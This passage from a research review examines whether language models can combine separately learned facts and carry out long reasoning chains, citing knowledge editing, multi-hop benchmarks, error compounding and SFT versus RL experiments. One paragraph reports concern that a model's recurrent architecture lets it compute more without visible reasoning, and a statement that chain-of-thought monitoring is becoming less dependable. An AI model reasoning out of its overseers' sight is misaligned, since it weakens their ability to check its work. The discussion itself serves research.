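| Implicit and explicit sentences | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
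| All formats | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

No score in the last column is above chance. In some rows the model also knew fewer single facts about the held-out people, probably because the extra material left less room for ordinary biographies. This cannot fully explain the chance-level scores, since the model knew 82% of those facts in the row with the best two-hop score. A model with a Llama-style architecture showed the same pattern.

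When pretraining contained no composed material, adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning data did not make up for the lack. Accuracy reached 8% on the people those questions covered and stayed at 1% on held-out people. Larger models, with up to 774 million parameters, did no better on held-out people.

The successes in the table may not be composition. Explicit statements, which spell out both steps, did not improve direct answers on their own. Implicit statements, which link a person straight to a friend's attribute, worked well, but they also covered the exposed people in the test, so the model could have stored many of the composed answers as single facts. Three-hop accuracy was 1% or 2% in every row, even for exposed people, as one would expect if the model had only stored two-hop answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations specific to each person and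 no reusable rule. Their experiment is good evidence that models trained on isolated facts in ordinary English text fail to combine them, but much weaker evidence that exposure teaches a model to combine facts.

### A fact that the second hop cannot use

Shi argues that fine-tuning puts new facts in the wrong form, and disputes that the model lacks any ability to reason with them. The evidence comes mainly from knowledge editing, in which a researcher changes one fact in a pretrained model and checks what follows from it. One edit made the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia. Asked for the official language of her country of citizenship, a fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", which repeats the new fact without going on to the language. A model trained with CaKE, an editing method that adds practice questions written by another language model, answered "Russian", giving the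 language of Russia, her country before the edit, instead of Latvia's.

Shi tested at which layers an unedited model uses the bridge entity, here a country, for the second hop. Shi recorded the model's hidden state at the country's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about" followed by the name), then inserted that state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" a person. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting it anywhere from layer 2 to layer 10 raised second-hop accuracy from 6% to as much as 20%, compared with 34% when the question named the country. Inserting it in late layers did not help. Blocking attention to the phrase showed that the model keeps using the phrase until about layer 24 of 28.

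Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the states in this range. At layer 24, the state at the bridge phrase was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% after it. In a further intervention, Shi replaced the bridge state in edited Qwen2.5 models with the unedited model's state for the new entity and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This is strong evidence that the bridge state matters, and the second step evidently works once it has a usable bridge.

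Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains that state directly. Let *s* be the subject of the new fact, *o* its new object, and *d*(*s*) a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of *s*". Write *h*ₜ for the state of the model being edited at the end of the phrase in layer *t*, and *e*ₜ(*o*) for the original model's state when it reads *o* in the neutral sentence. The method adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

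to the usual loss on the new fact and six paraphrases of it. The penalty shrinks as the model comes to process "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" as it would process "Latvia". A second penalty, *L*_keep, holds the same phrase in place for three other people, so that they do not become Latvian as well. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}}),$$

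where *L*_LM is the usual loss and *w* is 3. The layer *t* is the one where the model finishes using the bridge, which Shi chose on separate questions. The training data include no multi-hop questions.

Shi tested the method on 213 questions in which a new fact supplies the bridge to an old one. The first row of the table gives the unedited model's accuracy on the original versions of the same questions. AlphaEdit changes the early layers that store facts about a named subject.

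| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

The gains held up under stricter scoring, which rejects any answer that also names the bridge or the old answer. LEGIBLE then scored 45% to 53%, and the unedited models 30% to 37%. With Qwen2.5-14B it scored 78%, against 38% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Balesni and colleagues' half-invented questions, it reached 49% with Llama-3-8B and 41% with Qwen2.5-7B, well over half of the possible 67% and 66%, which the models scored when the question named the real entity.

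The choice of target explains most of this. Shi kept the layer, position and weight fixed and pulled the bridge state towards other targets. With Qwen2.5-7B, pulling it towards the embedding that makes the model output the new entity's name gave about 22%, and pulling it towards the name's input embedding gave about 26%. Both did worse than plain fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues' extra training signals had similar targets, which may be why they failed.

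LEGIBLE makes a description work like a name, which can be seen as turning a two-hop question into a one-hop question. Accuracy was about the same on the three quarters of questions that contained no training phrase word for word, so the method does more than drill the wording of the test. But someone must decide in advance which relation will serve as a first hop. The method also damages other knowledge. After an edit, Llama-3-8B kept 46% of its correct answers about the same relation for other subjects, compared with 26% after plain fine-tuning and 99% after AlphaEdit.

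LEGIBLE's benefit is limited to the facts it rewrites. When Shi used it to retrain true facts that Qwen2.5-7B could already state, one at a time, accuracy on new two-hop questions about them rose from 75% to 89%. When Shi wrote all 213 facts into one set of weights, accuracy reached 81%. Rewriting 120 facts of one relation barely changed accuracy on other facts of that relation, which went from 54% to 56%.

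### Whether the two explanations conflict

Both papers find that a model can state each fact and still fail to combine them, that ordinary practice questions do little for facts they don't cover, and that improvements are limited to particular people or facts. They differ on what a new fact lacks. Karmim and colleagues conclude that an individual must appear in composed contexts during pretraining. With LEGIBLE, however, a model could answer two-hop questions about fictional people who first appeared in fine-tuning and never appeared in composed examples. The exposure requirement is therefore too strong if it applies to everyone in a chain.

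Shi's chains, however, end with a well-known fact about a real entity, such as the language of Latvia, which was probably used many times as a second hop in pretraining text. Karmim and colleagues' held-out chains have no such fact. Both results make sense if the second fact needs prior use in compositions and the first needs only to produce a bridge that the model can use. The small transformers showed the same asymmetry. But new facts worked as first hops less often in these pretrained models than the layer-mismatch account predicted, succeeding in 11% to 30% of cases across Shi's two main tests after ordinary fine-tuning.

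One of Shi's results seems to contradict the other half of the prediction, that a new fact should fail as the second hop. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81% to 89% on questions that end in the new fact. But a model that gives the new answer to any similar question would score well without combining anything. Training repeated that answer for 40 epochs, with a separate set of added weights for each edited case, and made Qwen2.5-7B lose 58% of its correct answers about other subjects of the same relation.

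Shi tested LEGIBLE only on the half-invented version of Balesni and colleagues' task, where the second fact comes from pretraining. So no one has yet demonstrated a fix in a pretrained model for the original failure, where both facts are invented and learned separately. That failure may be harder to fix, because LEGIBLE copies the state the model already has for a familiar entity, and the model has no such state for an invented spouse called Hay.

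### Frontier models and the facts they learned in pretraining

The largest models have become much better at combining familiar facts without writing out their reasoning. By January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could directly answer 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions on a test that asked, for instance, which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5% on any question type, and the facts in each chain were unrelated enough that the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

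Those scores for Gemini and Opus depended on filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Filler contains no intermediate answers, but it gives the network more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Google offers no setting to turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the test used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning may still have inflated the result, although the model's failure on four-hop questions makes that less likely. The questions also came from a few templates.

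In September 2026, Subramani gave 24 prompts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions to answer immediately. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for all of them. Four of the questions are progressively harder versions of the same problem. The easiest asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The other three identify Belgrade indirectly, first through the Danube, then through a city on the Danube, and then through the person born in that city.

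| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. The difference between the models is too large to be luck, but the hop estimates are imprecise because 24 hand-written prompts are a small sample of all possible chains, and repeating a question only measures how reliably a model answers that question. Astra's scores of 70% and 62% are also too close to distinguish with 50 answers each. Astra may have skipped some steps, although Subramani thinks this is unlikely for most of the questions.

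Astra's design offers a possible explanation. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technology publication The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth, also called looping. OpenAI researchers objected to the resulting alarm and replied that the company had limited its use of the looped architecture. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quantified the limit in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, saying that the depth of Astra's computation graph, meaning the number of operations that must run one after another, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) gives more of the statement, in which Pachocki conceded that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable, but for reasons unrelated to architecture.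 OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and does not mention looping.

Subramani thinks looping could matter a great deal even within Pachocki's limit. A second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve stored facts, as in the small transformers, and carries forward far more information than a single written token could. Researchers could compare small transformers that were otherwise alike, but Astra and Sol may also differ in size, data and training. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to Astra's greater general intelligence.

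*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a later test that used Subramani's instructions to suppress reasoning and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra's figure was about four times Sol's and seven times GPT-4's. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, depth alone poorly predicts how much a model can work out before it writes anything. The test does not establish that looping explains the difference.

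All the frontier tests use facts that the models learned in pretraining, often from many different texts. GPT-4o, the strongest model that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned, could combine some facts from pretraining but failed on the invented pairs. It is still unknown whether Astra could combine two facts that it had learned separately in fine-tuning.

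## Reasoning chains longer than those in training

Most of the failures so far arose when a model had to answer immediately, without writing out its steps. Writing them out avoids that difficulty, but a model may still fail when a question needs more steps than its training examples did, even if it can do each step separately.

### Multiplication as a test

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiments on this failure in *Faith and Fate*. They described each problem as a computation graph, in which each node is a value and arrows run from an operation's inputs to its result. In long multiplication of 7 × 49, multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and appending the 3 gives 343. The depth of a graph is the length of the longest route through it, here four operations (producing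 63, the carry, 34 and 343). Its width is roughly the number of values the calculation must track in parallel.

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication, on logic puzzles, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. One version of the training data contained only answers, and another included every step. With the steps included, the model was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed completely on problems with wider or deeper computation graphs. Extending training on the answer-only multiplication data to 60 epochs, at a cost of $50,000, did not lead to grokking.

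"Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) concluded that the model was matching fragments of training solutions and had not learned the general procedure. To test this, the researchers searched the training data for each value in the model's working, together with all the steps leading to it. These fragments appeared there much more often when they came from correctly solved test problems than when they came from failed ones. This is only a correlation, and a model that had learned the procedure imperfectly might also do best on the steps it had practised most. Of the model's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size absent from training, 82.3% came with a mistake somewhere in the steps, which is harder to reconcile with a model that follows its own working.

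### The arithmetic of compounding

Dziri and colleagues also gave a second explanation, which does not depend on how the model finds each step. Suppose that each step is right with probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. A chain of *t* steps is then right with probability *pᵗ*. At 98% accuracy per step, a 30-step chain comes out right about 55% of the time, and at 95% about 21%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

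$$H_s = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil.$$

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

Because errors compound across steps, small improvements in per-step accuracy allow much longer chains. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain a model can complete at a given success rate about ten times as long.

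Dziri and colleagues' formal argument also allows for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, *c* the chance of getting from a wrong value back to the right one, and *sₙ* the chance of being right after *n* steps. With constant rates,

$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

which approaches *c*/(*c* + ε) as the chain grows. Dziri and colleagues assumed that *c* is much smaller than ε, because a model rarely stumbles from a wrong value to the right one, and concluded that failure on long problems is almost certain. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If a model makes an error on 2% of steps but has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error at each later step, the limit is 0.5/0.52, or about 96%, however long the chain.

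Models have improved a great deal since 2023, when GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, a reasoning model (one that writes a long chain of thought before answering), could carry out more than 2,100 steps of a simple task in one response, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Outsiders do not know how long these models' training chains were, so the result shows reliable execution but may not show generalisation to chains longer than those in training. Still, it shows that written reasoning has no general limit at a few dozen steps.

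*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) also reports high scores for open models, but its test is much weaker. Most of the sixteen models stayed near 100% on chains of up to 128 "if A then B" rules, where the correct answer was always "True". When one premise contradicted the chain and the benchmark's answer was "Indeterminate", the instruction-tuned models scored almost zero. A model that always answered "True" would produce both results.

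### When errors lead to more errors

The formula *pᵗ* holds only if a model is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this condition by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the facts and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

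The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had up to 32 billion parameters, and all but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step. Yet when answering without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to contain a mistake.

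Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the same vein. Larger models were just as prone to it, but reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes.

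Compounding is therefore only part of the explanation for ordinary models. An early error makes the running total wrong and also makes later steps less accurate.

### Which steps go wrong

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, looked for causes inside the model. They used seven tasks that can grow without requiring a new skill:

- following a coin through up to 50 people who each flip it or leave it
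- joining the last letters of up to 10 words
- multiplying a three-digit number by a longer one
- adding and subtracting up to 50 numbers
- counting the objects in a description
- working through two short computer programs by hand (two tasks).

Li and colleagues ran their main tests on four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They put worked examples in the prompt and did not fine-tune the models on the tasks, so they had to assume that the longer problems went beyond the models' training.

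In each task, one or two kinds of token accounted for most of the places where a solution first went wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B failed on 50 coin flips, 78.6% of its errors were the wrong person's name, meaning it had lost its place in the list. When it multiplied by a six-digit number, 96.3% of its errors came from taking the wrong digit or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places, and it rarely got the arithmetic itself wrong.

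The dominant errors became much more common as the problems grew, while all other errors changed little in total. This is consistent with simple compounding, which would also make the most frequent error account for most of the growth. But the type of error suggests why the error rate might rise with length, because a list of 50 people contains more wrong names to pick than a list of ten.

Li and colleagues then switched off attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer, one at a time and measured how the probability of the next token changed. The later heads that produce the answer were largely the same for right and wrong predictions, and they still carried a signal for the right token when the model was wrong. In earlier layers, one group of heads supported correct predictions and an almost entirely separate group supported errors. Switching off any one of several heads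 in the second group raised the probability of the right token by about 0.6, averaged over ten errors. The effect also appeared in 100 further errors, and predictions that were originally correct stayed correct. In these cases the model could evidently produce the right token, but other heads outweighed the signal for it.

The correction method applies this while the model is generating text. When the model is unsure of its next token, a small classifier picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The method switches off each one separately and takes a majority vote on the token. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. Some problem lengths differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

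| Model | Unchanged | With correction | With correction, given the exact position of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.1% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is 6.8 points, compared with 2.2 from fine-tuning the same model on the correct tokens at the places where it had gone wrong. The classifier also produced gains of 4.0 and 4.9 points on the two tasks left out of its training. The last column, where the method is given the positions of the errors, shows that finding them is a large part of the difficulty. Those positions are not available in real use. Even with them, Qwen2.5-7B failed on almost four problems in ten, so competition between heads accounts for only some of its failures.

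The differences between models are larger than any gain from the correction. On 50 coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.3%, about chance, while the newer Qwen3-8B scored 98.7% without its long reasoning mode. Li and colleagues suspect that RL on reasoning tasks made the difference but did not test this. Other researchers have directly tested how RL affects performance on longer problems, using data-structure tasks and four- and five-hop medical questions.

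### Training on a single length

The number of steps in the longest coin-flip problem in Qwen's training data is unknown. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write the intermediate strings before the final one.

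Models trained on a single number of steps did well on that number and failed on others. Similarly, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to bring the length back to four. This is a severe test, because a model trained only on two-step problems has no evidence that the number of steps can vary. Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 result is stronger evidence of poor generalisation, because the model was trained on problems of several sizes and still failed on larger ones.

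Zhao and colleagues also tested new combinations of the two operations. They trained a model on three of the four possible two-step sequences and tested it on the fourth, moving the first letter to the end twice. The model's written reasoning was correct every time, but its final answer was correct only 0.01% of the time, compared with 100% on the sequences it was trained on.

The opposite happened when the researchers trained a model on one order of the two operations and tested it on the reverse. Its final answers were all correct, although its written steps were all wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so the model could follow the order it knew and still get the right answer. The model generally learned the new sequence quickly when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. In a third set of tests, the researchers changed the format of the questions by inserting,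 deleting or replacing tokens. Insertions harmed performance most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations mattered more than changes to the surrounding words.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and becomes unreliable as questions move away from them. They support this with a bound on the expected loss on test questions, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

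$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here *R̂*_train is the average loss on the *n* training examples, *B* is the largest possible loss, and Δ measures how far the training and test distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the test uses only lengths absent from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is therefore consistent with failure on new lengths but does not predict it, and the evidence for such failure comes from the experiments.

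Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of letter puzzles. This largely answers the objection that small models may be a poor guide to large ones, and it is direct evidence that narrow fine-tuning can leave even a capable pretrained model unable to handle small changes. It is weaker evidence about models trained on long and varied reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues accept that failures in natural language may be subtler and depend more on the task. GPT-5's 2,100 steps seem to count against their general conclusion, unless its training already included chains of that length, which cannot be checked without access to the training data.

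### Splitting a long task into short ones

If models are reliable on short, familiar tasks, one remedy is to give them only such tasks. A harness is the software around a model that controls what text goes into each call and what happens to the output. Many harnesses add every step to one growing text. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps the input outside the prompt. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call, and combines the results.

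One study trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on short versions of six tasks, with and without a harness that could run code and make separate model calls, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, scores on the long versions rose along with scores in training. Without it, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. Where a short program could solve the task, the model also generalised well with a harness that only ran code. Tasks that required judging the meaning of many passages needed the separate model calls.

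Length in these tests means the amount of text, up to 4 million tokens, and much of the work splits into independent pieces that a harness can run in parallel. A harness could not run the hops of a multi-hop question this way, because later hops depend on the answers to earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing a chain by putting four tasks in a row, so that the model had to solve each one to unlock the next, with two attempts at each. They drew on 87 tasks that their fine-tuned model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time individually. By the compounding formula, it should have completed at least 0.975⁴, or 90%, of the sequences, but it completed 55.2% when working through all four tasks in one continuous run. Fine-tuning it to solve one task and pass the rest to a fresh copy of the harness raised the figure to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without the extra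 training, lowered the figure to 47.2%, below that of the continuous run. Separate calls therefore recovered much of the loss, but only after the model had learned how to use them. Unlike the hops in a multi-hop question, the later tasks also did not build on the earlier answers.

Learning to split one kind of task did not help much with others. After RL on the short tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on eight harder benchmarks rose from 15.3 to 22.3 with the harness, but it had scored 22.6 without the harness before RL. The stronger Qwen3.8-27B improved only from 46.1 to 48.5. RLM-27B, the same model fine-tuned on artificial tasks, reached 58.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks to teach a suitable way to split each benchmark's problems.

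## Fictional biographies with relation paths never seen in fine-tuning

A question can follow an unfamiliar relation path without being longer than the training questions. Cheng, Yin and colleagues studied such questions in *From Atomic to Composite* (December 2025), later renamed *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about invented people, with worked solutions that state every intermediate answer, so the task does not require latent reasoning.

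The invented world has 10,000 people and 39 relations. Each relation links a person either to another person, such as a spouse, boss or roommate, or to a detail, such as a phone number or hobby. Eight relations are symmetric, such as sibling, and eight pairs are inverses, such as parent and child. Three sentence templates per relation turn the facts into biographies. In one biography, Allison Hill has a pet called Whiskers, works under Lindsey Johnson and once shared a room with Shannon Krause. The questions come from random walks of two to five hops through the facts, such as the four-hop path sibling → employee → mentor → best friend.

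There are three levels of test question:

| Level | Relation path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar path | Appeared in training questions | Who is the boss of Justin Martinez's roommate? |
| New combination | Never appeared, but each of its relations did | What is the phone number of the boss of Justin Martinez's roommate? |
| Unseen relation | Includes a relation that no training question used | Who is the rival of Justin Martinez's roommate? |

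The second example is from the study. The other two are variations on it and assume that training covered roommate → boss but never asked about rivals. In the worked solution to the second example, Justin shared a room with Carl Jarvis, Carl's boss is Frederick Juarez, and Frederick's number is 6548113713. Scoring requires an exact match with the final answer, which a model could hardly guess here.

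### Remembered facts and supplied facts

Cheng and colleagues also controlled where the model gets each fact. Some of the biographies are in the training text, and the model must retrieve those facts from its weights. Other facts appear only in the prompt, next to the question. Weights-only questions need the first kind of fact, prompt-only questions need the second, and mixed questions need both. For instance, a mixed question might require the model to retrieve the name of Justin's roommate from its weights and the name of that roommate's boss from the prompt.

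The study treats mixed questions as the composed task and calls weights-only and prompt-only questions atomic skills. The term "atomic" is loose, because these questions also follow paths of several hops. Training on both types therefore covers chaining facts, but not switching between remembered facts and facts supplied in the prompt partway through a chain.

That extra step means the model needs more training data to learn mixed questions. It needed about 180,000 of them to do well on familiar paths, compared with 88,000 weights-only questions and 3,000 prompt-only ones.

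### What supervised fine-tuning carries over

After SFT on mixed questions, the model answered 90.3% of mixed test questions correctly on familiar paths, 76.3% on new combinations and 18.4% on paths with an unseen relation. After SFT on the two atomic skills alone, the figures were 35.2%, 28.2% and 24.1%. The second model's scores may vary so little because its training included no mixed questions, so this type of question was unfamiliar at every level.

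After SFT on mixed questions, the model got three quarters of the new combinations of relations right, and its accuracy collapsed only when a relation itself was new. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this training leads the model to memorise paths by rote, but a model that had only memorised paths should also have failed on new combinations. Zhao and colleagues' letter-puzzle model, trained on only three two-step sequences, did far worse. One likely reason is that seeing 39 relations in many different orders gives a model much more evidence that the parts can be rearranged.

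The size of that drop is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures for accuracy on unseen relations: 18.4% in the main table, 26.3% in the discussion of that table, and 7.8% in an appendix. All three are far below the score on new combinations, so accuracy clearly fell steeply. However, the atomic-only model's 24.1% is higher than two of these figures and slightly lower than the third, so it is unclear whether SFT on mixed questions left the model worse at unseen relations than a model that never practised mixed questions.

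### Two skills first, then reinforcement learning

The paper mainly proposes teaching both atomic skills by SFT and then using RL on mixed questions. The RL stage uses GRPO and rewards only an exactly correct final answer. The table compares this recipe with the alternatives, all tested on mixed questions. The RL stages that trained on mixed questions used 12,800 of them.

| Training | Familiar paths | New combinations | Unseen relation |
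|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on mixed questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| SFT on atomic skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| SFT on atomic skills, then RL on atomic skills | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| SFT on atomic skills, then RL on mixed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| SFT on atomic skills, then RL on atomic skills, then RL on mixed questions | 74.0% | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| SFT on atomic skills and mixed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

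RL on mixed questions roughly doubled the atomic model's accuracy at every level. RL on more atomic questions had little effect, so in this setting the model needed training on the composed task itself. He et al. found the same on data-structure tasks, though other experiments conflict on whether RL needs examples of composition.

In the last row, a single round of SFT on all three types of question reached 43.3% on unseen relations, which complicates the case for RL. If 18.4% is the right starting figure, adding the atomic questions to SFT closes about three quarters of the gap to the recipe's 50.9% without any RL. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a careful mixture lets SFT generalise too, but object that large numbers of mixed questions are hard to obtain in practice. That is a good reason to prefer the recipe, but it does not show that SFT cannot match it.

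A further experiment compared RL with more SFT on the same 12,800 mixed questions, from the same atomic start. It also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. All three methods improved the model considerably, with more SFT scoring best on familiar paths and RL on unseen relations. Even 50 to 400 mixed questions clearly improved the model with any of the methods. Once the model had both skills, it could evidently learn to combine them from very few examples, and RL mainly affected how far that ability generalised.

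### Whether both skills are necessary

Cheng and colleagues also varied the SFT before running the same RL. One model was trained on weights-only questions, another on prompt-only questions, and two more on 10% or 20% of the mixed questions. Only the model with both atomic skills improved substantially at all three levels. The two models trained on mixed questions gained almost nothing, although they began RL about as accurate as that model. The weights-only model gained more than they did, despite very poor starting scores. Accuracy before RL was therefore a poor predictor of improvement during RL.

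The three models had matched starting scores but unequal training, since the atomic model had seen about 91,000 questions and the other two at most 36,000. Another comparison removed this difference by giving the atomic and mixed SFT stages equal numbers of questions, with the same distribution of hop counts, before running RL on the same 90,000 mixed questions. The model that started from atomic SFT did better at every SFT size, down to 18,000 questions.

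In another set of runs, the researchers split the mixed questions between SFT and RL, with the SFT share ranging from 10% to 90%. One model trained on both shares. The other had atomic SFT and then the same RL questions, so it never saw the SFT share. The model that started with atomic SFT did better on unseen relations at every split, but the model trained on both shares did better on familiar paths when the SFT share exceeded 70%.

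The model also had to learn the atomic skills thoroughly. RL added much less when it began after 1,000 steps of SFT than after 2,000, and the benefit levelled off at about 3,000. By 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorised its SFT data, yet RL still worked as well as before.

The results are less clear on whether to teach the skills separately. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, trained a model to apply chains of string functions and found that SFT on composed solutions generalised better than SFT on single functions. They agree that gaps left by SFT persist through RL. Accuracy on unseen three-step chains reached 55% after RL when SFT had covered every function, but 36% when SFT had left out four, even though the RL data included those four. The studies may disagree about separate teaching partly because they define a single skill differently.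 An "atomic" question about a biography can involve several hops, while a single string function involves no chaining.

Cheng and colleagues repeated their main comparison on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The atomic start again did better, by about 13 points on unseen relations for the 3-billion-parameter model. Its advantage is therefore not limited to one model size, but all the tests used small models from one family and one type of artificial data. The templates also state each fact in one short sentence, so the model never has to work out from ordinary prose which relation a passage describes.

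### New solutions or more reliable ones

The paper presents its results as evidence that RL can create a skill rather than only making existing answers more likely. Its main support is a pass@k test with up to 512 sampled answers per question. Even with 512 samples, the atomic model did not match its RL-trained version at any of the three levels. But a model given SFT on 90% of the mixed questions nearly matched its own RL-trained version.

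Researchers dispute what such gaps mean in general. Here, the starting model already answered 24% to 35% of mixed questions correctly at the first attempt, so it could sometimes combine remembered and supplied facts. GRPO also needed some correct rollouts to learn from. The most natural reading is that RL took a method the model used occasionally and extended it to questions where the model had almost never used it successfully. This is a real gain in what the model can answer, but it does not establish Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that the strategy was absent beforehand.

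Greater initial randomness, which would let a model try more varied solutions, also does not seem to explain why the atomic model was easier to improve. Before RL, its predictions had an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.071, compared with 0.072 for a model given SFT on 30% of the mixed questions. After the same RL training, the atomic model's entropy fell to 0.029 and the other model's fell only to 0.061.

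Cheng and colleagues suggest that atomic SFT gives the two skills separate internal representations, which RL can then combine. They projected the models' hidden states onto two dimensions and found that atomic SFT moved the states for weights-only and prompt-only questions in different directions. SFT on mixed questions left them close together. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because only one type of question comes with a list of facts, and training on each type separately could push the states apart whether or not the separation helps.

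### How much of the collapse is a failure to recall

An appendix to the paper contains results that memorised paths do not explain well. The results come from three models, each trained with SFT on one type of question and tested on the same type.

| Type of question | Familiar paths | New combinations | Unseen relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights-only | 94.0% | 82.3% | 3.7% |
| Prompt-only | 98.5% | 95.5% | 69.5% |
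| Mixed | 90.3% | 76.6% | 7.8% |

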